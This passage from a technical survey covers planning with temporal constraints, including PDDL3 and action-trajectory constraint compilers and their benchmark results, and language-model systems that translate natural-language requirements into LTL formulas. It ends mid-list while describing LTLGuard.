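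PDDL3 does have quantifiers, which propositional LTLf lacks. They let one line cover any number of objects, though they add no expressive power when the set of objects is finite, because a formula can list every case. The order of the quantifier and the temporal operator affects the meaning. `(sometime (forall (?b - block) (on-table ?b)))` requires all the blocks to be on the table in the same state, while `(forall (?b - block) (sometime (on-table ?b)))` lets each block be there at a different time. The small set of operators also helps planner developers, who can work out an efficient way to handle each operator separately.

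### Compiling constraints into actions

Most planners are built to reach a goal, so a common way to handle constraints is compilation, which rewrites a problem with constraints as an equivalent problem without them. *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) presents a compiler called TCORE for the five untimed operators. TCORE changes the actions so that they block violations and record progress.

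TCORE relies on regression, which works out what has to be true before an action for a condition to be true after it. Let Γ_f(a) be the condition under which action a makes f true, and Γ_¬f(a) the condition under which it makes f false. The regression R(φ, a) replaces every atomic proposition f in φ with

Γ_f(a) ∨ (f ∧ ¬Γ_¬f(a)).

A fact f is true after an action if the action makes it true, or if it was already true and the action does not make it false. For the simple actions of Blocksworld, R(f, a) is "true" if a adds f, "false" if a deletes f, and f otherwise. Evaluating R(φ, a) in the current state therefore gives φ's value in the next state.

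TCORE applies this to each constraint and each instantiated action. It also adds monitoring atoms, which are extra propositions that store the information a planner needs about the trace. A "seen" atom records that a condition has been true at some point, and a "hold" atom records whether a constraint is currently satisfied.

| Constraint | Added precondition of action a | Added effect of action a |
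|---|---|---|
| (always φ) | R(φ, a) | none |
| (at-most-once φ) | ¬(R(φ, a) ∧ seen_φ ∧ ¬φ) | if R(φ, a), then seen_φ becomes true |
| (sometime-before φ ψ) | R(φ, a) → seen_ψ | if R(ψ, a), then seen_ψ becomes true |
| (sometime φ) | none | if R(φ, a), then hold becomes true |
| (sometime-after φ ψ) | none | if R(ψ, a), then hold becomes true; if R(φ, a) ∧ ¬R(ψ, a), then hold becomes false |

No later action can repair a violation of always, at-most-once or sometime-before, so TCORE gives each action a precondition that prevents such violations. A plan can still satisfy sometime and sometime-after constraints later, so for these TCORE adds the "hold" atom to the goal. It also sets the monitoring atoms to match the initial state, and reports the problem as unsolvable if that state already violates an always or sometime-before constraint.

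Take (sometime-before (holding blue) (on-table red)) and the action pick_up(blue). The action makes holding(blue) true, so R(holding(blue), pick_up(blue)) is simply "true", and the added precondition reduces to the atom that records whether red has been on the table. The action has no effect on on-table(red), so TCORE doesn't need to update that atom here. The action put_down(red) does make on-table(red) true and therefore has to set the atom. After compilation, the two actions look like this:

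```
(:action pick_up_blue
  :precondition (and (clear blue) (on-table blue) (arm-empty)
                     (seen-red-on-table))
  :effect (and (holding blue) (not (clear blue))
               (not (on-table blue)) (not (arm-empty))))

(:action put_down_red
  :precondition (holding red)
  :effect (and (on-table red) (clear red) (arm-empty)
               (not (holding red)) (seen-red-on-table)))
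```

The two actions that unstack blue from another block get the same new precondition as pick_up(blue). The other 14 of the 18 instantiated actions are unchanged. The atom starts false because red is on blue. If the arm moves red straight from blue to yellow, the atom is still false and the planner can't pick up blue. The precondition tests the atom before the action, so the compilation also preserves the strictness of sometime-before.

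For (sometime-after (holding red) (on-table red)), TCORE uses a "hold" atom that starts true, becomes false when the arm picks up red, and becomes true again when the arm puts red on the table. This atom stores the same information as the two-state automaton for G(holding(red) → F on-table(red)) in the previous section.

### Compiling with automata

An automaton can do the same job for a much larger class of formulas. *Planning with First-Order Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search* (Baier and McIlraith, 2006) translates a formula of finite LTL with quantifiers into a nondeterministic automaton and adds a proposition for each automaton state. After every action, logical rules update these propositions to show which states a run of the automaton could have reached. The new goal is that at least one of these states is accepting. The method handles "next", "until" and nested operators,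 as long as every quantifier with a temporal operator in its scope can be moved to the front of the formula.

The aim of the compilation was to let planners use heuristic search, which estimates how far each state is from the goal and explores the most promising states first. TLPlan, an earlier planner, could use progression to discard partial plans that had already broken a formula, but it had no guidance toward satisfying a formula it had not yet fulfilled. Baier and McIlraith compared it with FFX, a heuristic planner, on 64 problems in three domains. FFX solved 60 of the compiled problems and TLPlan solved 35, even though they gave TLPlan extra hand-written search advice. They did not find this surprising, because TLPlan searches blindly.

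Supporting such general formulas can require large automata. For example, the formula F p1 ∧ … ∧ F pn, which requires each of n conditions to be true at some point, needs an automaton with 2^n states to track which conditions have already been true. Building one automaton per condition and requiring all of them to accept avoids this growth. In the experiments, no automaton had more states than the size of its formula.

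A related method by Baier, Bacchus and McIlraith, in *A Heuristic Search Approach to Planning with Temporally Extended Preferences*, compiles preferences about the whole trace into preferences about the last state, together with a metric.

Bonassi and colleagues compared TCORE with Baier and McIlraith's compiler and with three planners that read PDDL3 constraints directly: OPTIC, MIPS-XXL and SGPlan. The fifth competition had no problems with hard constraints of this type, so they took plans for problems with preferences and turned the preferences that each plan satisfied into hard constraints, which ensured that all 416 resulting problems were solvable. They ran LAMA, a heuristic-search planner, on the compiled versions, and gave every system 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem.

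| Domain (problems) | TCORE | Baier and McIlraith | OPTIC | MIPS-XXL | SGPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rovers (94) | 92 | 35 | 33 | 11 | 0 |
| TPP (98) | 22 | 58 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Trucks (79) | 78 | 41 | 67 | 29 | 35 |
| Openstacks (90) | 88 | 78 | 89 | 89 | 0 |
| Storage (55) | 31 | 23 | 30 | 13 | 14 |
| Total (416) | 311 | 235 | 228 | 143 | 50 |

TCORE produced smaller output than the automaton-based compiler, with 21% to 87% fewer propositions and ten to a thousand times fewer effects. A later LTL compiler by Torres and Baier solved only 19 problems, even though its output grows polynomially in the worst case. OPTIC was usually faster than TCORE on the problems it could solve, because it didn't have to compile anything, but it ran out of time on many others.

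TPP is the exception. TCORE has to instantiate every action before it can regress anything, and it did not finish this step in several TPP problems. Baier and McIlraith's compiler works on the original, uninstantiated actions.

### Compiling without instantiating the problem

An action with k arguments can have up to n^k instances in a problem with n objects, so instantiation takes a lot of computation when there are many objects or arguments. Mantenoglou and colleagues developed two compilers that handle the five untimed operators without instantiation.

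LiftedTCORE extends regression to actions with variables by adding equations between arguments. For the action pick_up(x), regressing holding(blue) gives (x = blue) ∨ holding(blue), since the arm will hold blue if x is blue or if it holds blue already. The sometime-before constraint from the worked example then adds one precondition to the general action pick_up(x):

((x = blue) ∨ holding(blue)) → seen-red-on-table.

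LCC, the Lifted Constraint Compiler, does not use regression. It adds the same preconditions and effects to every action, and these check the state in which the action starts rather than the state it would produce. In the example, every action gets the precondition holding(blue) → seen-red-on-table. The planner can pick up blue too early, but it can't do anything afterward. Since each check comes one step late, LCC adds an action called fin, which must end every plan, to check the final state.

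Mantenoglou and colleagues tested the compilers on 280 new problems in seven domains from the 2023 competition, again with LAMA as the planner. Half had constraints about specific objects, and the other half had constraints with quantifiers. The table gives a range where the averages for the two halves differ.

| | LCC | LiftedTCORE | TCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, of 280 | 246 | 238 | 245 |
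| Average actions after compilation | 8 | 7 | 21,000 |
| Average effects after compilation | 63–67 | 58–60 | 95,000–96,000 |
| Average compilation time, seconds | 0.003 | 0.02–0.08 | 4.5–6.0 |

The much smaller files barely changed how many problems LAMA solved, probably because LAMA itself instantiates each problem before searching. The automaton-based compiler could not process two of the domains. On the 200 problems in the other five, it solved 158, while LCC and TCORE solved 173 each.

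Because LCC checks constraints late, the planner can waste effort exploring states that already violate one. On Quantum problems with quantified constraints, LAMA expanded an average of about 408,000 search nodes with LCC and 224 with LiftedTCORE. Planning was faster with LiftedTCORE on 161 of the 234 problems that were solved with both. However, LiftedTCORE's conditions are longer, which slows the planner when constraints contain quantifiers. On Labyrinth problems with quantified constraints, LAMA expanded fewer nodes with LCC.

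Neither new compiler is the best choice for problems with hundreds of constraints. Both add conditions to each general action for every constraint that any of its instances could affect, whereas TCORE adds conditions only to the instances concerned. TCORE performed best on the 2021 benchmark, which includes problems of this type.

### Which planners accept the constraints

Few planners support PDDL3 constraints directly, and most of those are old. SGPlan, MIPS-XXL and OPTIC accept them, but the papers describing these planners date from 2006 to 2012, and Mantenoglou and colleagues still cited the same three in 2025 as examples of direct support. Planners that accept the constraints can still perform poorly. SGPlan solved no problems in two of the five domains above, and Bonassi and colleagues found that OPTIC and SGPlan did poorly on problems with sometime or sometime-after constraints.

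Planning.wiki, a community reference for PDDL, rates planner support for :constraints as medium and their use as low. It describes constraints as facts that must be true in all states, which is true of "always" but not of "sometime".

LAMA and other classical planners need a compiler such as TCORE to remove the constraints first. They must also support conditional effects, which occur only if a condition is true when the action takes place, because the compilers use them to update the monitoring atoms. This requirement excludes many of the planners that could benefit most from LiftedTCORE and LCC. Planners that search without instantiating the problem can handle very large instances, but they do not accept trajectory constraints, and their support for conditional effects and complex preconditions is still limited.

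## Constraints on actions compared with constraints on states

PDDL3's constraints refer only to states. To write a rule about actions, such as "refuel the truck before driving it", an author has to find states that reveal the actions, and sometimes no such states exist. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* (Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala, 2022) proves this using a problem with only three actions.

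| Action | Precondition | Becomes true |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | p0 | e0 |
| a2 | p1 | e0 |
| a3 | e0 | goal |

In the initial state, p0 and p1 are true. The plans a1, a3 and a2, a3 both reach the goal, and both have the state trace

{p0, p1}, {p0, p1, e0}, {p0, p1, e0, goal}.

Suppose that every valid plan must contain a2. Only the plan a2, a3 complies. The truth of a state constraint depends only on the state trace, and the two plans have identical traces, so any state constraint accepts both plans or rejects both. More powerful temporal operators do not remove this limit. LTLf has it too if its atomic propositions describe only states.

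The same thing could happen in practice if a software agent can delete a file with either its own permissions or an administrator's. If the domain records only that the file is gone, no state constraint can forbid the agent from using the administrator's permissions.

In classical planning, the sequence of actions determines the state trace, because the initial state is fixed and each action has a single outcome.

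### When states reveal the actions

Two different plans can have the same state trace only if, in some state, two different actions are possible and lead to the same next state. This never happens in Blocksworld, where the change from one state to the next always determines the action. If red is on blue in one state and in the arm in the next, the action was unstack(red, blue). An LTLf formula can therefore identify an action by the change it makes. For example, holding(red) ∧ X on-table(red) is true exactly when the next action is put_down(red).

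Huang and colleagues use this method in their LTL experiments, in which an agent searches a house for a coin. They write "visit a certain room right after picking up the coin" as

G((¬has_coin ∧ X has_coin) → X X room).

The pick-up happens between the current state and the next one, so the visit comes two states later. The prompt includes a warning to the language model to be careful about the number of X operators.

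Even when the traces differ, PDDL3 may be unable to express the difference. Bonassi and colleagues give the example of requiring a truck to drive from city1 to city2. The constraint (sometime (at truck1 city2)) is too weak if the truck can also get there from other cities. In LTLf, F(at(truck1, city1) ∧ X at(truck1, city2)) expresses the requirement, but PDDL3 has no equivalent of X, the "next" operator. For their experiments, they wrote action constraints in five domains and then rewrote them as state constraints. They managed this for all five in LTLf but for only three in PDDL3. In the other two, the states held enough information for LTLf, so the obstacle was PDDL3's small set of operators.

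If the traces are identical, a new predicate can make them differ. In the three-action example, a2 could also make a proposition used-a2 true, and (sometime (used-a2)) would then reject the plan a1, a3. For rules about order, each action can have a predicate that records whether it was the last one executed. Each action makes its own predicate true and all the others false, so every state after the initial one shows which action led to it.

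This requires editing the domain, and Bonassi and colleagues object that an author has to add predicates and revise the actions again for each problem with different action constraints. Always recording the most recent action, whichever it is, avoids the repeated work. But it gives the planner more states to search, because the same arrangement of blocks counts as a different state for each action that can produce it. PDDL3's operators can also give unexpected results on these records. For example, at-most-once counts unbroken runs of states, so it would allow an action to occur twice in a row.

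### "Never stack block1 on block2"

One of Huang and colleagues' problems has seven blocks, with block1 initially on block7, and adds the sentence "Do not stack block1 on top of block2". An author could try either of these PDDL3 constraints:

```
(always (not (on block1 block2)))
(at-most-once (on block1 block2))
```

Which one is correct depends on the initial state.

| Constraint | If block1 starts elsewhere | If block1 starts on block2 |
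|---|---|---|
| always not on | correct | violated in the initial state |
| at-most-once on | allows one stacking | correct |

If block1 starts on block2, at-most-once lets it leave but never return. Since each constraint fails in one of the two cases, neither can go in the domain file as a rule for all problems. In LTLf, one formula covers both cases:

G(¬on(block1, block2) → G ¬on(block1, block2)).

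The formula means that once block1 is off block2, it stays off for the rest of the plan. PDDL3's grammar excludes this formula because one temporal operator is inside another.

Huang and colleagues' reference solution, in plain PDDL, is their do-not-stack predicate:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?ob ?underob)
  :precondition (and (clear ?underob) (holding ?ob)
                     (not (do-not-stack ?ob ?underob)))
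  :effect (and (arm-empty) (clear ?ob) (on ?ob ?underob)
               (not (clear ?underob)) (not (holding ?ob))))
```

The problem file adds (do-not-stack block1 block2) to the initial state. No action changes this fact, so the arm can never stack block1 on block2, wherever block1 starts. Rules about order take more work because the domain has to record what has already happened. For "You must visit the corridor before the pantry", the reference solution adds three predicates, a precondition and a conditional effect, similar to those TCORE would add automatically.

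The state constraint and the action constraint are equivalent here because only stack(block1, block2) can put block1 on block2. Mantenoglou and colleagues describe a version of Blocksworld in which the arm can also move towers of two blocks. If that version had a separate action for placing a tower on another block, the arm could put a tower with block1 at its base on block2 without executing stack(block1, block2). The state constraint would still rule this out. State constraints are therefore safer when the outcome matters, since they cover every way of reaching it, including actions added to the domain later. Action constraints are better when the method matters.

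### Operators for actions

Bonassi and colleagues apply the five untimed PDDL3 operators to actions and add two more, always-next and pattern. The operators' arguments are action formulas, which combine the names of instantiated actions using "not", "and" and "or". A plan executes exactly one action at a time, so every action formula is equivalent to a list of allowed actions. For example, ¬a allows every action except a, and a ∧ b allows no action if a and b are different.

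| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (always φ) | every action in the plan satisfies φ |
| (sometime φ) | at least one action satisfies φ |
| (at-most-once φ) | no more than one action satisfies φ |
| (sometime-before φ ψ) | if an action satisfies φ, an earlier one satisfies ψ |
| (sometime-after φ ψ) | if an action satisfies φ, that action or a later one satisfies ψ |
| (always-next φ ψ) | if an action satisfies φ, the next one satisfies ψ |
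| (pattern φ1 … φk) | actions satisfying φ1 to φk occur in this order, possibly with others between them |

The block1 rule becomes (always (not (stack block1 block2))), whatever the initial state. Here at-most-once counts each action separately, even when they are consecutive. The always-next operator works like strong next, so an action that satisfies φ can't be the last one in the plan. The pattern operator can also express a minimum count, so (pattern a a a) requires a to occur at least three times. No operator sets a maximum other than zero or one.

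In the problem with three blocks, always-next can express Huang and colleagues' rule that whoever moves red must move yellow immediately afterwards:

```
(always-next
  (or (put_down red) (stack red blue) (stack red yellow))
  (or (pick_up yellow) (unstack yellow red) (unstack yellow blue)))
```

As soon as the arm has set red down, its next action must be to lift yellow.

Huang and colleagues write that PDDL3's constraint syntax cannot express action constraints. This is true in general, but (always-within 2 (holding red) (holding yellow)) enforces the required constraint in this problem. Once the arm is holding red, it can only set red down, which takes one step and leaves one step to lift yellow. This solution depends on the details of Blocksworld, and they could not have used it with TCORE, their compiler for PDDL3, because TCORE handles only the untimed operators.

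### Compiling action constraints with PAC-C

Bonassi and colleagues' compiler, PAC-C, turns a problem with action constraints into an ordinary planning problem. An action's name is enough to determine whether the action satisfies a formula, so PAC-C doesn't need regression. It adds propositions that store the relevant history and changes the actions as follows.

| Constraint | Changes to the actions | Added to the goal |
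|---|---|---|
| (always φ) | remove all actions that do not satisfy φ | nothing |
| (at-most-once φ) | actions satisfying φ require "done" to be false, and make it true | nothing |
| (sometime-before φ ψ) | actions satisfying φ require "done" to be true; actions satisfying ψ make it true | nothing |
| (always-next φ ψ) | actions satisfying φ make "request" true; actions satisfying only ψ make it false; actions not satisfying ψ require it to be false | "request" is false |
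| (sometime φ) | actions satisfying φ make "got" true | "got" is true |
| (sometime-after φ ψ) | actions satisfying ψ make "got" true; actions satisfying only φ make it false | "got" is true |
| (pattern φ1 … φk) | actions satisfying φ1 make "stage 1" true; for later stages, actions satisfying φi make "stage i" true if "stage i−1" is already true | "stage k" is true |

Each constraint has its own copies of these propositions. For sometime-after, "got" starts out true, because an empty plan satisfies the constraint.

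In the red and yellow example, put_down(red) makes "request" true. Only the three actions that lift yellow are then possible, because the other 15 instantiated actions require "request" to be false. Lifting yellow makes "request" false again. In the shortest plan, which Huang and colleagues give, the arm lifts yellow and puts it back on the table before picking up blue.

PAC-C never adds actions. Bonassi and colleagues prove that a plan solves the original problem exactly when the corresponding sequence of modified actions solves the compiled one. Plans for the compiled problem are therefore as long as those for the original, whereas some compilers for LTLf make plans longer. Only the pattern operator introduces conditional effects, so a planner that doesn't support them could still handle the other six operators if the original domain has no conditional effects.

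### Does a planner benefit from action constraints?

In their experiment, Bonassi and colleagues used constraints as advice to help a planner find plans or find shorter ones. They wrote constraints for 160 problems in five domains from the fifth International Planning Competition and ran LAMA with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem. They also expressed the same advice as PDDL3 state constraints, compiled with TCORE, and as LTLf formulas about states, compiled with Baier and McIlraith's automaton-based compiler. The table gives the number of problems solved.

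| Domain (problems) | No constraints | Action constraints, PAC-C | PDDL3, TCORE | LTLf, Baier and McIlraith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks (30) | 15 | 22 | 18 | 11 |
| Storage (30) | 20 | 30 | 28 | 13 |
| Rovers (40) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| TPP (30) | 30 | 30 | not available | 17 |
| Openstacks (30) | 30 | 30 | not available | 5 |

In Storage, hoists move crates into depots, and a crate left at the entrance can block later ones, which LAMA's heuristic does not account for. The constraints required the hoists to fill the areas furthest from the entrance first and lift each crate at most once, and LAMA then solved every problem. In Trucks, the constraints allowed each package to be loaded only once.

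LAMA already solved all the problems in the other three domains, so the constraints there were meant to shorten plans. In TPP, trucks buy products at markets and bring them to a depot, and LAMA tended to send all the trucks back and forth. With PAC-C and constraints that allowed only one truck and fixed its route, plans were 40 actions shorter on average. The average saving was 7 actions in Rovers and 3 in Openstacks. In the two domains where the constraints were meant to help LAMA solve more problems, plans became longer by an average of 6 actions in Storage and 1 in Trucks.

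Much of the benefit came from the advice itself, regardless of the language used to express it. In the three domains that had a PDDL3 version, LAMA solved 75 of 100 problems without constraints, 86 with PDDL3 constraints (TCORE) and 92 with action constraints (PAC-C). Action constraints therefore had a fairly small advantage over PDDL3 in these domains, but they could also express the advice for TPP and Openstacks.

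The LTLf version solved only 44 of the same 100 problems, but this result may not apply to other formulas. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) tested several compilers with LAMA on 30 problems that had published PDDL3 constraints, with a limit of 180 seconds for compiling and planning. LAMA solved all 30 with Baier and McIlraith's compiler and also with TCORE. The 30 problems covered only six tasks, two each from Openstacks, Rovers and Storage, with varying numbers of constraints.

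### Actions as propositions in LTLf

LTLf can also express action constraints if the trace includes propositions that name actions. In the three-action example, F a2 then accepts a2, a3 and rejects a1, a3. Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2011), in *Specifying and computing preferred plans*, use a similar language for preferences, in which occ(a) means that action a occurs. They write "never drive while it is snowing" as

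always(¬(∃x∃y occ(drive(x, y)) ∧ isSnowing)).

This formula combines an action with a state (the snow). It can't be written with PDDL3's constraints, which apply only to states, or with the seven action operators, which apply only to actions. Bonassi and colleagues leave constraints on both actions and states to future work.

A plan passes through one more state than it has actions, so anyone who uses such formulas must decide which state to pair with each action. *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning* (2024) writes a path as s0 a0 s1 a1 …, ending in a state, so each action follows the state in which it starts. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) groups each action with the state it leads to, as in s0 (a1, r1, s1) …, where r1 is the environment's reaction. If we used these two arrangements to evaluate formulas on the Blocksworld plan,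 the action propositions would be true at different steps.

| State | Action paired with its starting state | Action paired with its resulting state |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | unstack(red, blue) | none |
| s1 | put_down(red) | unstack(red, blue) |
| s2 | pick_up(blue) | put_down(red) |
| s3 | stack(blue, red) | pick_up(blue) |
| s4 | none | stack(blue, red) |

The formula G(stack(blue, red) → clear(red)) is true if actions are paired with their starting states, because red must be clear before the arm can put blue on it. It is false if they are paired with their resulting states, because blue covers red in s4. Replacing each action a with X a converts a formula from the starting-state pairing to the resulting-state pairing.

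The pairing also affects "next" at the end of a plan. Suppose a plan ends with put_down(red), and the constraint is G(put_down(red) → X_w pick_up(yellow)). If each action is paired with the state that results from it, put_down(red) is at the last step, where weak next is always true, so the plan satisfies the constraint. If each action is paired with the state before it, the final state adds a step with no action. pick_up(yellow) is false at that step, so the plan violates the constraint.

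LTLf can even describe the planning domain in this way. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) uses formulas meaning that if the current state satisfies a condition and the agent correctly performs an action, the next state must have the corresponding effect. "Correctly" means that the action's preconditions are true and no other action happens at the same time. Without the second requirement, a solver that chooses the truth values could make two actions true at once.

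### What each language can express

Limits on the height of a stack are a borderline case. Huang and colleagues formalize one using a new height function, and write that PDDL3's constraint syntax cannot express state constraints that need new predicates. But a fixed limit doesn't need one. This constraint limits every stack to two blocks:

```
(always (not (exists (?x ?y ?z - block)
  (and (on ?x ?y) (on ?y ?z)))))
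```

The domain file needs a new predicate or function if one rule has to work with a different limit in each problem. The domain could store the height of each block, and stack(x, y) could set the height of x to one more than that of y. The precondition of stack could then compare this height with the limit.

In the table below, "direct" means that the author can state the requirement without changing the domain's predicates or actions, and "edit" means that the author can state it only after changing them. The LTLf column assumes a finite set of objects and propositions for both states and actions. No entry is "impossible", because each requirement depends on a limited amount of information about the plan so far, which new predicates can store.

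| Requirement | Plain PDDL | PDDL3 | PDDL with action constraints | LTLf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a state | edit | direct | direct if particular actions always cause it; otherwise edit | direct |
| Visit a state | edit | direct | direct if particular actions always cause it; otherwise edit | direct |
| Forbid an action | edit | direct in some domains; otherwise edit | direct | direct |
| One action immediately after another | edit | direct in some domains; otherwise edit | direct | direct |
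| Limit an action to two uses | edit | edit | edit | direct |
| Reach a state within ten steps | edit | direct | edit | direct |
| Limit the height of stacks | edit | direct for a fixed limit; otherwise edit | edit | direct for a fixed limit; otherwise edit |

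## How language models translate requirements into temporal logic

A language model can translate "don't enter the kitchen until the stove is off, then check the window" into a formula in one step. Many systems instead split the work into lifting, translation, grounding and reassembly, which makes it easier to see which step caused an error.

### One sentence in four steps

Suppose the robot's software knows four atomic propositions: in_kitchen, stove_on, check_window1 and check_window2.

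| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting | the original sentence | "Don't p1 until p2, then p3", where p1 is "enter the kitchen", p2 is "the stove is off" and p3 is "check the window" |
| Translation | the lifted sentence | ¬p1 U (p2 ∧ F p3) |
| Grounding | the three phrases and the list of known propositions | p1 = in_kitchen, p2 = ¬stove_on, p3 = check_window2 |
| Reassembly | the lifted formula and the grounded phrases | ¬in_kitchen U (¬stove_on ∧ F check_window2) |

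Lifting helps because it turns sentences from different domains into the same pattern. "Don't open the valve until the pressure is low, then log the reading" has the same lifted form as the kitchen sentence, so a model that has learned to translate one can translate the other.

Lifting fails when a placeholder covers the wrong words. If p1 stands for "don't enter the kitchen", the lifted formula becomes p1 U (p2 ∧ F p3), with no negation. A program that grounds p1 by looking for the most similar name will probably choose in_kitchen, which requires the robot to stay in the kitchen until the stove is off. Pronouns also cause difficulty, because in "go to the stove and turn it off" the system has to work out what "it" refers to before grounding the phrase.

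A misplaced parenthesis can change a formula's meaning. For example, (¬p1 U p2) ∧ F p3 allows the robot to check the window before turning off the stove. If the model translates "then" as the next operator, X, the robot must check the window exactly one step after turning off the stove.

Grounding requires choosing between two windows, but the sentence doesn't specify which one. It also requires mapping "the stove is off" to the negation of stove_on. Even a reasonable choice can change the requirement, here by turning a constraint on an action ("enter") into one on a state (in_kitchen).

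Reassembly is plain substitution, so it doesn't require a language model, but the substituted expressions need parentheses. If the map divides the kitchen into two regions, p1 becomes in_kitchen_a ∨ in_kitchen_b. Without parentheses, a "¬" before this expression negates only in_kitchen_a.

### Sentences with more than one formula

The kitchen sentence is ambiguous, so even a perfect translator can't determine which meaning the speaker intended. The speaker may want the window checked after the stove is turned off, wherever the robot is, or may expect the robot to go into the kitchen at that point and check the window there.

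| Reading | Lifted formula |
|---|---|
| The robot may stay outside | ¬p1 U (p2 ∧ F p3) |
| The robot must go in | ¬p1 U (p2 ∧ F(p1 ∧ F p3)) |

If the robot switches the stove off remotely and checks the window from the hall, its plan satisfies the formula that lets it stay outside but violates the one that requires it to go in.

Both formulas also require the stove to go off at some point, which the speaker may not have intended. Replacing U with W in the stay-outside formula isn't enough, because ¬p1 W (p2 ∧ F p3) is true whenever the robot never enters the kitchen, even if the stove goes off and nobody checks the window. The formula (¬p1 W p2) ∧ (¬p2 W (p2 ∧ F p3)) avoids this loophole. It doesn't require the stove to go off, but if the stove does go off, a window check has to follow.

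In *ConformalNL2LTL*, Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case from their dataset. A robot has to avoid one region until it reaches a certain street "while delivering" an item from a house to an office. They accept the formula that allows the delivery at any time and reject the one that places it after the arrival at the street, although they acknowledge that both readings are possible. A translator's score therefore depends partly on whether its interpretation matches that of the people who wrote the answers.

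### The systems of 2023

Four systems from 2023 introduced most of the ideas that later work builds on.

In *NL2TL*, Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T5, a model that converts one text sequence into another, on lifted sentences paired with formulas. They created the dataset of 28,000 pairs with language models and human annotators. To handle complete sentences, they either added a separate step that recognizes the atomic propositions or fine-tuned the model further on each domain. The further fine-tuned model reached over 95% accuracy using less than 10% of the training data. The model receives no feedback on a new sentence, so mistakes in either step go undetected.

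Lang2LTL, by Liu, Yang and colleagues, also uses separate modules to extract the phrases that refer to landmarks, link each phrase to a proposition, and translate the lifted sentence. NL2LTL, by Fuggitti and Chakraborti, matches a sentence to predefined patterns such as the DECLARE templates. It then ranks the candidate formulas, using filters that check for conflicts and for formulas that make others redundant. Templates prevent malformed formulas, but NL2LTL cannot correctly translate a requirement that fits none of them.

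In *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), the model breaks the sentence into fragments and translates each, and the user can edit, delete or add these sub-translations before the model tries again. A user can easily spot a wrong operator in a fragment, but an error in how the fragments are combined is harder to spot. For the kitchen sentence, ¬p1 U p2 and F p3 both look right on their own, but joining them with ∧ lets the robot check the window too early.

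*LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the nl2spec researchers' results on 36 hard sentences. With Codex, an older OpenAI model, nl2spec translated 44.4% correctly without help, 58.3% with better examples in the prompt and 86.1% with a user's corrections. NL2LTL translated only one sentence correctly (2.7%).

A more recent system, GraFT, keeps the lifted pipeline but gives the models fewer choices. English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, observe that earlier systems let a language model choose each token, or piece of text, from its whole vocabulary, even when only a few tokens could be correct. GraFT uses BERT, a small language model, for lifting, and uses a grammar to limit the translation model's output during training. English and colleagues report average accuracy gains of 5.49% end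 to end and 14.06% on domains outside the training data. The grammar excludes malformed formulas but not well-formed ones with the wrong meaning.

### Building a requirement as a tree

Industrial requirements are usually longer and more deeply nested than instructions to a robot. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems and had GPT-4o translate them directly. Only 49 formulas were correct, although the model identified 98.5% of the atomic propositions. Its main difficulty was combining them. For example, one requirement was that in a certain navigation mode the output "will be set" to one of four computations. GPT-4o left out the "eventually" operator, so its formula requires the output to be set immediately.

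Their system, Req2LTL, has the model build a tree instead of a formula. The model first identifies the scope of the whole requirement, such as "globally" or a particular operating mode. It then keeps splitting the rest at temporal and logical operators until only atomic propositions remain. A fixed program checks the tree and converts each node into LTL, so the parentheses always match the tree. Without an outer scope, the tree for the kitchen sentence would look like this:

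```
until
├── in_kitchen = false
└── and
    ├── stove_on = false
    └── eventually
        └── check_window2 = true
```

Req2LTL adds "globally" when a sentence specifies no scope. This default suits a controller's permanent requirements but not a one-off instruction. In G(¬p1 U (p2 ∧ F p3)), the formula inside G must hold at every step, including the last, so a finite plan could satisfy it only by ending with the stove off and the robot checking the window.

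Ma and colleagues compared Req2LTL with adapted versions of the 2023 systems, all using GPT-4o. They also removed parts of Req2LTL to see how much each contributed.

| Method | Correct formulas (%) | Valid syntax (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 43.8 | 89.3 |
| NL2LTL | 55.4 | 91.5 |
| nl2spec | 56.3 | 91.9 |
| NL2TL | 65.2 | 94.6 |
| Req2LTL | 88.4 | 100.0 |
| Req2LTL without the tree | 65.2 | 98.2 |
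| Req2LTL without step-by-step splitting | 58.9 | 94.6 |
| Req2LTL without validation feedback | 84.8 | 90.2 |

Asking the model for the whole tree at once gave worse results than using no tree, so the gain depends on building it in stages. The advantage also depends on the complexity of the requirements. Req2LTL and NL2TL both scored between 94% and 97% on three academic benchmarks, whose sentences average 15 tokens instead of 44.

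The validation feedback covers structural errors: an "until" with only one branch, an illegal nesting or a proposition with a missing field. It can't detect when a well-formed tree has the wrong meaning, and 13 of the 112 formulas were still wrong. Ma and colleagues attribute these errors to ambiguity or missing context. In one, the model translated "as soon as possible" as F, although the engineers meant the next step. Req2LTL can draw the tree as a diagram, which engineers used to correct all 13 formulas within ten minutes. This shows that such errors are easy to repair, but not how often engineers would notice them if they didn't already know the formula was wrong.

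The reference formulas may contain errors too. One requirement prescribes a weighted average of two sensors "unless" the system switches to one sensor or the GPS signal returns. The reference formula uses strong "until", so a run in which neither ever happens violates it. Weak "until" would fit the English better.

Other systems also put an intermediate form between the sentence and the formula. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite each requirement in structured English to make the result easier to validate. The "gray-box" method of Shukla and colleagues (2025) gives the model a structured representation of the requirement and combines curated examples with fine-tuning. According to Andresel and colleagues, it then checks correctness with verification tools. Such tools can find a formula that conflicts with a system model or a reference formula, but they will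 miss a wrong formula that agrees with everything they check it against.

### Small models with symbolic checks

LTLGuard, the system that Andresel and colleagues developed, uses open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, small enough to run locally, so a company doesn't have to send confidential requirements to an outside provider. It combines four kinds of help:

- It retrieves similar sentences and their formulas from a collection of 137 lifted examples and adds them to the prompt.
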